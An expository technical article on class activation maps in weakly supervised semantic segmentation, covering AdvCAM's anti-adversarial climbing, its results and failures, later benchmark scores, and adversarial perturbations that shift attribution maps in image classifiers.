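# Manipulation of attribution maps in weakly supervised segmentation, and defences against it

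## How a classifier's attribution map becomes a segmentation label

An attribution map is an image-sized grid of scores that records how much each location in a picture contributed to a neural network's output for one class. If a network classifies a photograph as "dog", its map for that class might have high scores over the dog's head and scores near zero over the grass. People use these maps to check what a network relied on and, in weakly supervised semantic segmentation (WSSS), as training labels. The task in WSSS is to assign a class to every pixel, and a second network learns to do this from the maps instead of from outlines that a person drew around each object.

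Attribution maps are easy to change. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) altered images too slightly for a viewer to notice. The network still output the same class, but the high scores moved to a different part of the image. Someone who controls the network can also make its maps misleading without reducing its accuracy. A distorted map gives a wrong explanation of the classifier's output, and a wrong mask if it is used as a segmentation label. The same sort of computation, run in the opposite direction, can make a map a better label.

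The main reason to use attribution maps as labels is that they save annotation time. *Anti-Adversarially Manipulated Attributions for Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation and Object Localization* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reports that pixel-level annotation takes about 4 minutes per image for images with 2.8 objects on average, and more than 90 minutes for a large image of a complex street-like scene. Listing the classes present in an image takes far less time, and many public datasets already include such lists.

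### From feature maps to a class score

A convolutional network passes an image through successive layers of filters. The last convolutional layer outputs a stack of feature maps: small grids, often 14 × 14 cells, each of which responds to some visual pattern such as fur or a wheel rim. Write $f_k(i,j)$ for the value of feature map $k$ at cell $(i,j)$, and $Z$ for the number of cells. In the simplest architecture, global average pooling then replaces each feature map by its mean, and the final layer takes a weighted sum of the means, with a separate weight $w_k^c$ for each feature map and class:

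$$y_c = \sum_k w_k^c \, \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} f_k(i,j)$$

The result $y_c$ is the logit, or raw score, for class $c$. Most networks also add a constant, the bias, which we can leave out here.

Two functions turn logits into probabilities. Softmax makes the classes compete:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{y_c}}{\sum_j e^{y_j}}$$

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Two classes with logits 4 and 2 get probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, as do two with logits 14 and 12. The sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-y_c})$, computes each class's probability from that class's logit alone. It suits images that contain several kinds of object, since "person" and "horse" can both be close to 1, and it is the usual choice for WSSS.

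Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, noticed that one can apply the weights before averaging instead of after. This gives a score for every cell, the class activation map (CAM):

$$\mathrm{CAM}_c(i,j) = \sum_k w_k^c \, f_k(i,j)$$

In shorthand, $\mathrm{CAM}(x) = w_c \cdot f(x)$ for an image $x$. Both steps are linear, so their order makes no difference to the total, and

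$$y_c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \mathrm{CAM}_c(i,j)$$

The logit is the average of the map. (Zhou and colleagues write it as the sum, because they leave the division by $Z$ out of their pooling.) Take an invented 4 × 4 map for "dog", where the dog fills the eight cells of the two middle rows, head to the left, and the top left cell contains its leash:

| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
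| 6 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scores add up to 32, so the logit is 32/16 = 2 and the sigmoid gives a probability of 0.88. Any other arrangement of the same 32 points would give the same logit, so a map's high scores can in principle move a long way without changing the prediction.

The identity holds only for the raw map. Before display, software usually sets negative scores to zero, divides by the maximum and enlarges the grid to the size of the image. Dividing by the maximum discards the scale, so two images with quite different logits can produce heat maps that look identical.

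CAM also needs global average pooling directly before the final layer, and many networks lack it. Rebuilding and retraining the classifier VGG-16 to fit raised its top-1 error on ImageNet, a large benchmark of labelled photographs, from 30.38% to 33.40%, according to Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*. Their alternative takes the weights from gradients. The derivative of the logit with respect to one cell of a feature map measures how much the logit would rise if that cell's value rose slightly. Grad-CAM averages these derivatives over the cells and uses the average as the weight of the whole feature map:

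$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial f_k(i,j)}, \qquad \text{Grad-CAM}_c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c f_k\Big)$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Selvaraju and colleagues include it because negative cells probably belong to other classes, and without it the maps sometimes spread beyond the target object. In a network with global average pooling, every derivative equals $w_k^c/Z$, so the weights match those of CAM up to a constant that normalisation removes. In other networks, the gradient is only a local linear approximation of the layers above, and the map's average need not equal the logit.

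### From map to mask

The standard WSSS pipeline runs as follows.

1. Train a classifier on images whose only annotation is the list of classes present.
2. For each training image and each class on its list, compute an attribution map.
3. Keep the cells whose score exceeds a threshold. The region that remains is the seed.
4. Refine the seed into a pseudo-mask. One common tool is the conditional random field, which favours giving neighbouring pixels of similar colour the same label. Another is a network that estimates which pixels belong together and spreads labels from confident regions to uncertain ones.
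5. Train a segmentation network on the pseudo-masks as though a person had drawn them.

Some recent methods merge these stages into a single training run. Either way, the finished segmentation network works without the classifier's maps, and its users may never have seen one.

The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of pixels that the prediction and ground truth share, divided by the number that either covers. For the invented dog, a threshold of 20% of the maximum, the value Zhou and colleagues used to draw bounding boxes, keeps every cell above 2. The seed then has five cells, four on the dog and one on the leash. The dog has eight cells, so the union is 5 + 8 − 4 = 9 and the IoU is 4/9, or 0.44. The same calculation gives 7/12, or 0.58, for the background. Mean IoU (mIoU) is the average over classes, which is 0.51 here. On real benchmarks, researchers normally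 sum each class's intersections and unions over the whole test set before dividing, so large objects count for more than small ones.

Lowering the threshold to 5% of the maximum would recover the dog's body. The seed would gain three cells, all on the dog, and the IoU would rise to 7/9. This rarely works as well on real maps, because their background cells also have low positive scores.

The two main benchmarks are PASCAL VOC 2012, which has 20 object classes plus background and 10,582 training images in the version that WSSS papers use, and MS COCO 2014, which has 80 object classes plus background and about 82,000 training images. Plain CAM seeds do badly on both. *Region-CAM* (Cai and Abhayaratne, 2025) reports that they reach 46.51% mIoU on the VOC training set and 20.15% on the COCO validation set.

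One reason attribution maps can miss parts of an object is the training objective. A classifier can recognise a dog from its head, and an image-level label doesn't require it to use the legs. With a sigmoid and the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient on the logit of a class that is present has magnitude one minus the predicted probability. This is 0.12 at a logit of 2 and about 0.0025 at a logit of 6. Once the head alone brings the logit to 6, there is almost no gradient left to make the classifier use the rest of the animal. Lee and colleagues similarly note that small discriminative regions provide enough information for classification.

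Average pooling already reduces the problem, because low scores anywhere in a feature map lower its average. With max pooling, a single strong cell would be enough to produce a high score. Zhou and colleagues tested both on the classifier GoogLeNet. The top-5 classification error was 13.2% with average pooling and 13.9% with max pooling, and the top-5 localisation error was 43.00% and 45.26% respectively. The choice of pooling therefore affected localisation somewhat more than classification, though neither difference is large.

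Coarse resolution adds errors at the edges, since a 14 × 14 grid cannot follow the outline of a leg. The labels also cause errors. *Literature Review on Emerging Trends in Pseudo-Label Refinement* (Zhang and Zhang, 2025) gives the example of chimneys in pictures labelled "smoke". If the two nearly always appear together, the classifier can rely on the chimney without losing accuracy. The map may then accurately show what the network used, but it is a bad mask for smoke because it marks the chimney.

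*SSR*, by Bi, Xiao and colleagues, describes maps from convolutional networks as covering too little of the object, while those from newer vision transformers, which compare all parts of an image with each other, tend to spill into the background. The *SSR* method builds on CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. Its seeds reach 78.7% mIoU on the VOC training set, and its final segmentations score 79.5% on VOC validation images and 50.6% on COCO. *ModuSeg* (2026), which separates finding objects from naming them, reports 86.3% on VOC and 56.7% on COCO.

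It is debatable how weak the supervision in such systems still is. Cai and Abhayaratne object to adding the Segment Anything Model (SAM) to methods that are supposed to use only image labels, because SAM learned from more than a billion masks. The objection seems fair when comparing scores, but it matters less to someone who just wants a good segmentation network.

### Small changes to an image

An adversarial perturbation is a small change $\delta$ to an image, computed to alter what a network outputs. Researchers usually define "small" by a ball around the original image, meaning all images within a distance $\epsilon$, called the budget. One common distance, ℓ∞, is the largest change to any single pixel value, so with $\epsilon = 8$ on the usual scale from 0 to 255, every value may move by up to 8. Another, ℓ2, is the Euclidean length of the change, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$. A colour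 image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and an ℓ2 budget of 8 would allow a change of 8 to one of them or about 0.02 to all of them. Budgets under different distances therefore can't be compared by their numbers alone.

The standard way to search the ball is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the reference attack. Let $L$ be the quantity the attacker wants to increase, for instance the classifier's error. For the ℓ∞ ball, each step is

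$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t))\big)$$

The attacker computes the gradient of $L$ with respect to every pixel value, moves each value by the step size $\alpha$ in the direction that raises $L$, and applies $\Pi$, which returns any image outside the ball to the nearest point in it. For ℓ∞, $\Pi$ clips each value to within $\epsilon$ of the original. For ℓ2, the attacker divides the gradient by its length instead of using only its signs, and scales $\delta$ back to length $\epsilon$ whenever it is longer.

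PGD finds a point in the ball where the loss is high, but doesn't guarantee that it is the worst one. Mądry and colleagues restarted the search 100,000 times from random points around individual test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, which suggests that other gradient-based searches would do little better. They acknowledge that isolated worse points may exist. A network that withstands PGD has passed a hard test, but it could still fail on a perturbation that PGD missed. Only a certificate, which is a guarantee covering every perturbation below a given size, rules that out.

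### Measuring how far a map has moved

To say that a perturbation changed a map, one needs a measure of similarity between two maps. Top-k intersection takes the $k$ highest-scoring pixels before and after, and reports the share that appear in both sets. Kendall's rank correlation uses every pixel. It goes through all pairs of pixels and checks whether the two maps agree on which member of the pair scores higher. With $C$ agreeing pairs, $D$ disagreeing pairs and $n$ pixels,

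$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

This rank correlation is 1 when the two orderings are the same, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and 0 when they are unrelated. Maps often contain many zeros, and pairs of tied values count as neither agreement nor disagreement, so a version of the formula that corrects for ties is preferable.

Suppose four pixels score 10, 6, 4 and 3 in the original map and 5, 7, 4 and 3 afterwards. Only the first two pixels have changed order relative to each other, so $\tau$ = (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. The top-1 intersection is zero and the top-2 intersection is 100%, so results can depend heavily on $k$. The two measures can also diverge on real images. In *Robust Attribution Regularization* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2019), an attack on one photograph of a windflower left a top-1000 intersection of 0.1%, or a single pixel, while Kendall's correlation was still 0.26.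 Ignoring ties, that means about 63% of pixel pairs kept their order.

Neither measure accounts for where pixels are. If every high score on a thin object moves one pixel to the right, the top-k intersection can fall sharply even though the map would look the same to a person. *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions* (Kamath, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) proposes versions that give credit when high scores fall on nearby pixels. These are all measures of attributional robustness, the degree to which a map stays the same under imperceptible changes to the image. Faithfulness, the degree to which the map reflects what the network used, is a separate property, since a method that always highlighted the centre of the image would be perfectly robust but useless.

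### Ways of altering a map

*AR2* (Zhang, Wang and Zhao, 2025) found that ordinary noise, blur and weather effects shift or fragment the CAMs of standard networks, and that these shifts coincide with lower accuracy. Maps can also be manipulated deliberately, in four main ways that differ in what the manipulator changes and what has to stay fixed.

- An attribution attack perturbs the image so that the map changes while the predicted class does not. Ghorbani and colleagues state it as an optimisation problem: maximise the difference between the maps of $x$ and $x + \delta$, keeping $\delta$ within an ℓ∞ budget and the prediction the same.
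- An attacker can instead perturb the image so that the predicted class changes while the map stays as it was. Someone who inspects maps in order to catch adversarial images would then find nothing unusual.
- Model manipulation leaves the images alone and changes the network's weights or architecture, so that its maps mislead while its accuracy holds. This requires control over the network, which a supplier has and an outsider who can only submit images lacks.
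- A well-meaning user can perturb the image to make the map more complete. Since the logit is the average of the CAM, changing pixels so as to raise the logit must raise the map's total score, and with luck the increase falls on parts of the object that the original map missed. Lee and colleagues built their method, AdvCAM, on this idea.

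## Changing an image to make its map cover the whole object: AdvCAM

AdvCAM changes the input image to a trained classifier, step by step, until the class activation map covers more of the object. Lee, Kim and Yoon introduced it in 2021 in *Anti-Adversarially Manipulated Attributions for Weakly and Semi-Supervised Semantic Segmentation*. A year later, Lee and colleagues added tests on COCO and on drawing a box around a single object.

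At the time, a popular way to enlarge a map was to erase parts of the image. Wei, Feng and colleagues (2017), in *Object Region Mining with Adversarial Erasing*, trained a classifier, computed its CAMs, and erased the top 20% of each map from the training image by filling it with the dataset's average pixel value. They then retrained the classifier on the altered images. With the dog's head gone, the classifier had to rely on another part, such as the body, and the next map marked that. They repeated this until the classifier could no longer learn the task properly, then merged all the erased regions into one mask. With a separate background detector and an extra step to filter out noise, the method reached 55.0% mIoU on the VOC validation set, a record for 2017.

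It is hard to know when to stop erasing. Wei and colleagues use one stopping rule for the whole training set, but a small bird may be erased after one round while a large dog needs several. Once the dog is erased, the only evidence left for "dog" is the leash or the lawn. *Find it if You Can* (2020) describes this problem, in which attention spreads to background that is highly correlated with the object. *Knowledge Transfer with Simulated Inter-Image Erasing for Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation* (2024) adds the opposite error, where too little erasure leaves the map incomplete. Erasure also pushes the image towards the classifier's decision boundary, and once the image crosses it, the map may be wrong altogether.

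### Adversarial climbing

AdvCAM erases nothing. It moves the image away from the decision boundary by raising the logit $y_c$ of the class whose map is needed:

$$x^t = x^{t-1} + \xi \,\nabla_{x^{t-1}}\, y_c^{t-1}$$

Here $x^0$ is the original image, $\xi$ is the step size and $t$ is the step number. Lee and colleagues call this procedure adversarial climbing. It adds the gradient to the image, whereas an attacker would subtract it to make the classifier miss the dog.

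PGD inspired the climbing step, but the two differ in more than direction. The climbing step uses the gradient itself instead of its signs, and it doesn't project the image back into a ball around the original. An attacker needs that projection to keep the change invisible, but AdvCAM needs the altered image only to compute its map, so the change can be visible. Only the number and size of the steps directly limit how far the image moves. Lee and colleagues used $T = 27$ steps with $\xi = 0.008$.

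Raising the logit raises the map's total score, but whether that improves the seed depends on which cells increase. In the invented 4 × 4 dog map, raising the logit from 2 to 3 adds 16 points. If they all go to the three highest cells, raising them from 10, 6 and 6 to 21, 9 and 8, the threshold, set at 20% of the maximum, rises from 2 to 4.2. The seed shrinks from five cells to three, and the dog's IoU falls from 0.44 to 0.38. If the points go instead to the dog's four weakest cells, raising them from 1, 1, 1 and 0 to 5, 5, 5 and 4, the threshold stays at 2. The seed then covers the whole dog plus the leash, with an IoU of 0.89.

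Later steps tend to add noise, so AdvCAM sums the maps from all the steps, including the original, and divides by the maximum:

$$A = \frac{\sum_{t=0}^{T} \mathrm{CAM}(x^t)}{\max \sum_{t=0}^{T} \mathrm{CAM}(x^t)}$$

On VOC training images, seeds from the summed map reach 55.6% mIoU, compared with 54.0% for seeds from the last map alone. The gain comes from precision, the share of seed pixels that lie on the object, which rises from 64.4% to 66.9%. Recall, the share of the object that the seed covers, falls from 78.2% to 77.6%.

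### Holding the high scores fixed

Climbing on the logit alone can go wrong in two ways. It may activate other objects that often appear alongside the target, since a dining table is evidence for a chair. It may also pile more score onto the dog's head, which, as in the first dog example, makes everything else look weaker after normalisation. Lee and colleagues therefore replace $y_c$ in the climbing step with a longer objective:

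$$L = y_c^{t-1} - \sum_{k \neq c} y_k^{t-1} - \lambda \,\big\| M \odot |\mathrm{CAM}(x^{t-1}) - \mathrm{CAM}(x^0)| \big\|_1$$

The first term raises the target logit. The second lowers the logits of all other classes, so a change that raises both "chair" and "dining table" gains little. The third is a penalty that adds up how far the high-scoring cells have moved from their original values. The mask $M$ selects these cells and is 1 wherever $\mathrm{CAM}(x^{t-1})$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$ and 0 elsewhere. The symbol $\odot$ denotes cell-by-cell multiplication, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Lee and colleagues used $\lambda = 7$ and $\tau = 0.5$ for segmentation.

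The mask changes from step to step, so a cell that starts at 0.3 and climbs past 0.5 enters the mask, and the penalty then pulls it back towards 0.3. Weak cells can therefore grow freely only up to about $\tau$. This limit matters little for making seeds, because a cell only needs to pass the seed threshold.

The penalty accounts for most of the improvement on VOC. Plain CAM seeds score 48.8%, while AdvCAM scores 50.43% with $\lambda = 0$ and 55.55% with $\lambda = 7$. Climbing without the penalty therefore adds about 1.6 points, and the penalty adds another 5.1. Lee and colleagues describe the $\lambda = 0$ case as having no regularisation, but $\lambda$ multiplies only the third term, which limits scores. If they followed their formula, the suppression of other classes was still active, and the comparison measures the effect of that third term alone.

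The exact values of $\lambda$ and $\tau$ matter less. The curve flattens once $\lambda$ passes 5, and varying $\tau$ between 0.3 and 0.7 changes the seed score by less than one point. The number of steps matters a good deal without regularisation, because seed quality peaks at around step 8. Climbing therefore also has to be stopped at the right time, but regularisation makes the timing much less important.

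### Do the weak features grow most?

Lee and colleagues expect climbing to favour the parts of the object that the original map missed. They draw on an existing explanation of adversarial attacks, in which a classifier relies on a few features that are strongly correlated with a class and very many that are only weakly correlated with it. Each cell of the last feature map depends on a large area of the image, so changing one pixel affects many features. If a thousand features of weight 0.01 all rise by 0.1, they add 1 to the logit, as much as a single feature of weight 1 rising by 1. Climbing does the opposite of an attack, which succeeds by pushing many weak features the wrong way at once. If those features include the dog's back and legs, the map should spread there.

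To check, they took 100 images and divided each cell's score after $t$ steps by its original score. They counted cells that started at 0.5 or above as discriminative, and those between 0.1 and 0.5 as non-discriminative. Scores rose in both groups, but more in the non-discriminative cells, where they grew by a factor of less than 2. With regularisation, that factor was 2.5 or more.

These ratios don't establish that weak features receive more of the increase, because the weaker group would show larger ratios even if climbing added the same amount everywhere. A cell that goes from 0.2 to 0.4 doubles, while one that goes from 0.8 to 1.0 grows by a quarter, though both gain 0.2. Ratios are still the right thing to measure if the aim is a better seed, because a cell passes the threshold according to its score relative to the maximum. The larger gap under regularisation is partly a result of the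 penalty itself, which holds the strong cells' scores in place.

There is also the question of whether the features that grow belong to the object at all. Here Lee and colleagues offer three pieces of evidence:

- **Loss landscapes.** They plotted the classification loss around an image, moving along a mix of the manipulation direction and a random direction. The surface was flatter for climbing than for an attack. Earlier research had linked flat surfaces to robustness, and robustness to features that people find meaningful.
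- **Gradient maps.** In example images of a person and a cat, the pixel gradients were very noisy at first and outlined the target more clearly after 5, 10 and 20 steps.
- **Paths through feature space.** They used t-SNE, a technique for drawing high-dimensional data in two dimensions, to plot the features of cat and bird images along with 20 successive versions of one image from each class. Both paths led away from the boundary between the classes without straying far from their own class.

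The flat surface is the least convincing of these. For an image that contains the class, the loss and its gradient both shrink towards zero as the logit rises, so the surface would flatten on the climbing side whether the growing features belonged to the dog or to the grass. The link to human perception also draws on work about networks that are robust throughout, but AdvCAM leaves an ordinary network unchanged. The t-SNE plot shows only two paths, and t-SNE preserves neighbourhoods better than distances.

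Comparing the seeds with human-drawn masks tests the claim more directly. Lee and colleagues measured noise as the proportion of pixels that the seed marks as foreground but that are really background. Without regularisation, noise rose steeply after about 15 steps, so the newly added regions were mostly background. With regularisation, it stayed below the level of the original CAM for up to 30 steps. On VOC, then, regularised climbing does find more of the object, whatever the reason, while unregularised climbing does so only at first.

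### Results

Lee and colleagues compared AdvCAM with plain CAM, refining both with the same network, IRN, which spreads labels until they meet an estimated object boundary. The scores are mIoU in per cent.

| | Plain CAM | AdvCAM |
|---|---|---|
| VOC training images, seed | 48.8 | 55.6 |
| VOC training images, pseudo-mask | 66.3 | 69.9 |
| VOC validation images, final segmentation | 63.5 | 68.1 |
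| COCO training images, seed | 33.5 | 37.2 |
| COCO training images, pseudo-mask | 42.9 | 46.0 |
| COCO validation images, final segmentation | 41.4 | 44.4 |

On VOC, refinement with IRN shrinks AdvCAM's advantage from 6.8 points to 3.6, presumably because IRN can recover some of the missing object parts by itself. The final segmentation network still gains 4.6 points. The same type of network, DeepLab, reached 76.8% when trained on human-drawn masks, so AdvCAM closed about a third of the gap to that result.

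The seed scores are somewhat higher than one could expect in practice. Lee and colleagues, like earlier researchers, tried a range of thresholds on the finished map and reported the best result. Finding the best threshold requires human-drawn masks, so someone with only image labels would have to guess it.

AdvCAM doesn't change the classifier, so it can be combined with other methods. One of these is SEAM, which trains the classifier to give consistent maps when the image is transformed. Adding AdvCAM improved SEAM's seeds on VOC from 55.4% to 58.6%, and those of Grad-CAM++ from 47.7% to 50.7%. Both gains are about half as large as the gain for plain CAM.

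The effect also depends on the size of the object. On about 5,000 COCO images, with 30 steps, recall for the ten classes with the largest objects rose from 60.4% to 65.7%. For the ten classes with the smallest objects, recall fell from 73.0% to 64.9%, while precision rose from 11.5% to 18.5%. The original maps for forks and handbags spilled far into the background, and climbing made them tighter. Lee and colleagues attribute this to suppressing the other classes, which removes irrelevant patterns, and to raising the object's scores, which lowers the background scores after normalisation.

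They also tested localisation, where the task is to draw a box around one object, on CUB-200-2011, a set of photographs of 200 bird species. Top-1 localisation accuracy requires both the right species and a box that overlaps the true one well enough. For a classifier trained with CutMix, which pastes patches of one training image into another, climbing alone raised this accuracy from 57.6% to 62.5%, and adding regularisation raised it to 64.9%. Box accuracy with a required IoU of at least 0.7 rose from 23.4% to 32.5%. Classification accuracy stayed at 78.3% because the classifier did not change. On ImageNet, with a plain CAM classifier, localisation accuracy rose from 51.9% to 55.0%.

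Climbing alone supplied two thirds of the localisation gain on the bird photographs, whereas most of the gain on VOC came from the penalty. This may be because a bird photograph usually has a single subject and few other objects for the map to spread to. The settings also differed. The bird classifiers use softmax, which gives logits of a different scale, and Lee and colleagues reduced $\lambda$ from 7 to 0.01 for them.

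### Failures

AdvCAM sometimes includes rails in the mask for "train" and a sink in the mask for "toilet". This happens because climbing strengthens features that are weakly correlated with the class, such as the rails that accompany trains, along with the object itself.

The suppression term can't help with rails, because VOC has no class for them and so no logit to lower. COCO does have a class for sinks, but the term failed there too. *Cross Language Image Matching for Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation* (2022) gives rivers and railways as examples of the same error in other methods, and uses CLIP to suppress such backgrounds. Its seeds reached 56.6% on VOC, one point above AdvCAM's.

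Suppressing other classes can also lower seed quality. COCO's masks for "dining table" include everything on the table. AdvCAM lowers the logits for "bowl" and "bottle" while raising the one for "dining table", which removes those objects from the map, and seed quality for the class dropped sharply. Lee and colleagues blame the ambiguous label, and a map of the bare table is arguably not wrong. But it still counts as an error on the benchmark, and a segmentation network trained on such masks would learn to leave out objects that the ground truth includes.

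ImageNet's boxes cause a similar mismatch. Some images show several objects of the class but have a box around only one, so a map that correctly covers them all scores worse.

*Model-Assisted Labeling via Explainability for Visual Inspection of Civil Infrastructures* (2022) used AdvCAM outside the standard benchmarks, to propose masks for human annotators to correct, and reports that climbing typically increases noise. The low noise on VOC may therefore not carry over to images that look very different.

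### Cost, and cheaper ways to a larger map

Each climbing step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, and AdvCAM repeats the climb for every class in every training image. *Class Re-Activation Maps for Weakly-Supervised Semantic Segmentation* (2022) timed the process from training the classifier to producing seeds for all VOC training images. Plain CAM took 0.7 hours and AdvCAM took 316 times as long, about 221 hours. The ratio was similar on COCO, which works out to more than 1,600 hours for AdvCAM.

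That paper also provides an outside check on the COCO results. AdvCAM improved its seeds from 33.1% to 35.8%, a smaller gain than the 3.7 points Lee and colleagues found, but its pseudo-masks improved by 3.2 points, almost the same gain as in the original paper.

Its own method, ReCAM, changes the training instead of the image. It uses each class's CAM to pick out that class's features, then trains a second classifier on them with a softmax, which makes similar classes compete. Its seeds on VOC scored 54.8%, slightly below AdvCAM's. After refinement with IRN, ReCAM scored 70.9% and AdvCAM 69.9%, and ReCAM took about 6 hours in total, compared with 226 for AdvCAM. Using both together gave the best seeds, at 56.6%, but the refined masks scored 70.5%, slightly below ReCAM alone.

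Region-CAM, which Cai and Abhayaratne published in 2025, leaves the image and the classifier unchanged. It adds up the positive gradients from several layers, groups pixels whose early-layer features are similar, and gives every pixel in a group the group's average score. A high score on part of a dog's back therefore raises the scores of similar pixels on the rest of the back. This method raised seed quality on the VOC training set by 13.6 points to 60.12%, about twice AdvCAM's gain, though with a different classifier and a slightly lower starting point.

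### Benchmark scores in 2025 and 2026

AdvCAM's 68.1% on VOC was the best result from image labels alone in 2021. Newer methods score far higher, and much of that progress comes from models pretrained on other data. In *CRF Loss is How Networks Should Learn Boundaries in Weakly Supervised Segmentation*, Li and Boykov (2026) sort recent methods by what they use besides image labels. Their own system, DS-CRF, takes its maps from an image model trained partly on captions and its boundaries from SAM. *DiCLIP* (2026) combines CLIP with a diffusion model, a network that generates images. In *TAG*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) use SAM3, a version of SAM that takes a class name as a prompt and returns masks for that class.

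| System | Used besides image labels | VOC validation | COCO 2014 validation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvCAM (2021) | nothing | 68.1 | 44.4 | Lee and colleagues |
| PCRE (2025) | nothing | 75.5 | 47.2 | Li and Boykov |
| ExCEL (2025) | CLIP | 78.4 | 50.3 | Li and Boykov |
| DiCLIP (2026) | CLIP, diffusion model | 78.8 | 48.7 | *DiCLIP* |
| DS-CRF (2026) | caption-trained model, SAM | 81.1 | 56.5 | Li and Boykov |
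| SAM3, no further training | SAM3 (no image labels) | 83.5 | – | Zhu and colleagues |
| TAG (2026) | SAM3 | 89.5 | – | Zhu and colleagues |

"Nothing" here means nothing beyond ordinary pretraining on a large image collection, which all these systems have. Zhu and colleagues used the 2017 version of COCO, so their COCO scores, 63.5% for plain SAM3 and 67.6% for TAG, don't belong in the same column. *ModuSeg*'s scores, given earlier, are between those of DS-CRF and TAG on VOC and level with DS-CRF's on COCO.

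Some of the differences in score have little to do with the maps. Test-time augmentation, which runs the network on rescaled and flipped copies of each image, adds about three points on each benchmark. Without it, DS-CRF scores 77.8% on VOC and 53.7% on COCO. PCRE is the fairest successor in the table to compare with AdvCAM, and it leads by 7.4 points on VOC but only 2.8 on COCO. Methods that use only image labels have improved much more slowly on COCO, the harder benchmark.

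SAM3 scores 83.5% on VOC without training on any VOC labels, which is higher than nearly every weakly supervised system. It learned to outline objects from masks during pretraining, so this score is weak evidence of how much a model can learn from image labels. TAG's gain of 6 points over SAM3 is more informative, because Zhu and colleagues kept SAM3 fixed and trained 3.1 million added parameters using only lists of the classes present in each image.

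They also found that the main difficulty had shifted from outlining objects to classifying them. On ADE20K, a benchmark of varied everyday scenes, correcting SAM3's categories while keeping its outlines raised mIoU by 47.2 points. Giving it perfect outlines while keeping its category scores lowered accuracy. AdvCAM addressed the earlier problem of finding an object's full extent when its class was already known.

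Chang, Chen and colleagues (2026) still use CAMs, but argue in *Escaping the CAM Shadow* that the field has concentrated on refining the maps and neglected the part of the segmentation network that learns from them, where label errors accumulate.

Label strength also predicts scores less well than it used to. *Weakly Supervised Segmentation as Semantic-Based Regularization* (2026) lists networks trained from points, scribbles and boxes at 69.0%, 75.9% and 76.3% on VOC. ExCEL uses image labels and CLIP and scores higher than all three, though with a different network.

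A few published scores don't belong in the comparison. For example, *Instance-Guided Class Activation Mapping for Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation* (Torabi, Gaihre and colleagues, 2025) reports 86.6% on VOC and describes its method as weakly supervised, but the method uses ground-truth masks to guide the maps.

### A map of a different image

The term "anti-adversarial" describes the direction of the step, not a defence against an adversary. Lee and colleagues present AdvCAM as a way to improve segmentation and localisation. If an attacker has already altered an image so that the high scores are on the background, AdvCAM starts its ascent from that altered image. The penalty would help the attacker somewhat, because it holds the highest scores, which are now on the background, at their starting values.

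An AdvCAM map also does not explain the classifier's decision about the original photograph. The average of $\mathrm{CAM}(x^t)$ is the logit for $x^t$, and every image after $x^0$ has been altered. With 27 steps, only one of the 28 maps in the sum comes from the original. In the second dog example, the hind legs end up well above the threshold, although they contributed almost nothing to the classifier's score for the original photograph. The enlarged map shows where the score could grow if the pixels were changed in a suitable way.

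If a classifier recognised a dog from its head alone, a plain CAM could reveal that, and AdvCAM would tend to hide it. This matters a great deal to someone checking whether the classifier relies on a small or irrelevant cue, but it hardly matters for training a segmentation network, where the mask only has to match the dog. Cai and Abhayaratne also distinguish maps meant to capture what contributed to a prediction from maps meant to cover an object.

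## Moving the map while the predicted class stays the same

AdvCAM changes an image so that its map covers more of the object. An attacker can use much the same computation to move the map somewhere else. Starting from an image $x$ with attribution map $A(x)$, the attacker looks for the perturbation $\delta$ that solves

$$\max_{\delta}\; D\big(A(x),\,A(x+\delta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon, \quad \text{class}(x+\delta) = \text{class}(x)$$

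$D$ measures how different the two maps are. The first condition keeps the change too small to see, and the second ensures that someone who checks only the predicted class won't notice the attack. The attacks below use gradients computed through the network, so the attacker needs a copy of it.

In practice, $D$ is a smooth substitute for the top-k intersection. The intersection itself has no useful gradient, because it jumps when a pixel enters or leaves the top $k$ and is flat everywhere else. Attackers maximise $D$, then score the result with the top-k intersection.

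### Four cells with the same average

An attack can change a CAM greatly without changing the predicted class, because the logit is the average of the map's scores and doesn't depend on their positions. Suppose a dog fills the left half of a picture, and its map has four cells in a row with scores (8, 4, 0, 0). If an attack turns the map into (0, 0, 4, 8), the scores still add up to 12, so the logit is still 12/4 = 3 and the sigmoid still gives a probability of 0.95. If the seed consists of all cells that score at least half the maximum, the threshold is 4 for both maps. The first seed is the two cells on the left, which match the dog exactly, and the second is the two on the right, which miss it entirely. The IoU between the two seeds is 0.

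In this example, both maps give the same logit, but that doesn't guarantee that a small perturbation of the image can produce the second map. The attacker would have to remove 12 points of evidence from the half with the dog and create 12 points in the other half, where there may be only grass.

Keeping the predicted class the same is somewhat easier than keeping its logit the same, because the logit only has to stay higher than the others. If the runner-up class has a logit of 1, the total for "dog" can fall from 12 to just above 4 before the prediction changes.

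### The attacks of Ghorbani and colleagues

The first large set of experiments used maps with a separate score for every pixel. Ghorbani and colleagues attacked three kinds:

- The simple gradient map scores each pixel by the size of the logit's derivative with respect to that pixel.
- Integrated gradients adds up the gradients at many points between a reference image and the photograph, then multiplies by the difference between the two.
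- DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference image and passes the differences back to the pixels.

Each map was divided by its sum, so an attack had to change the relative importance of pixels and could not succeed by scaling the whole map.

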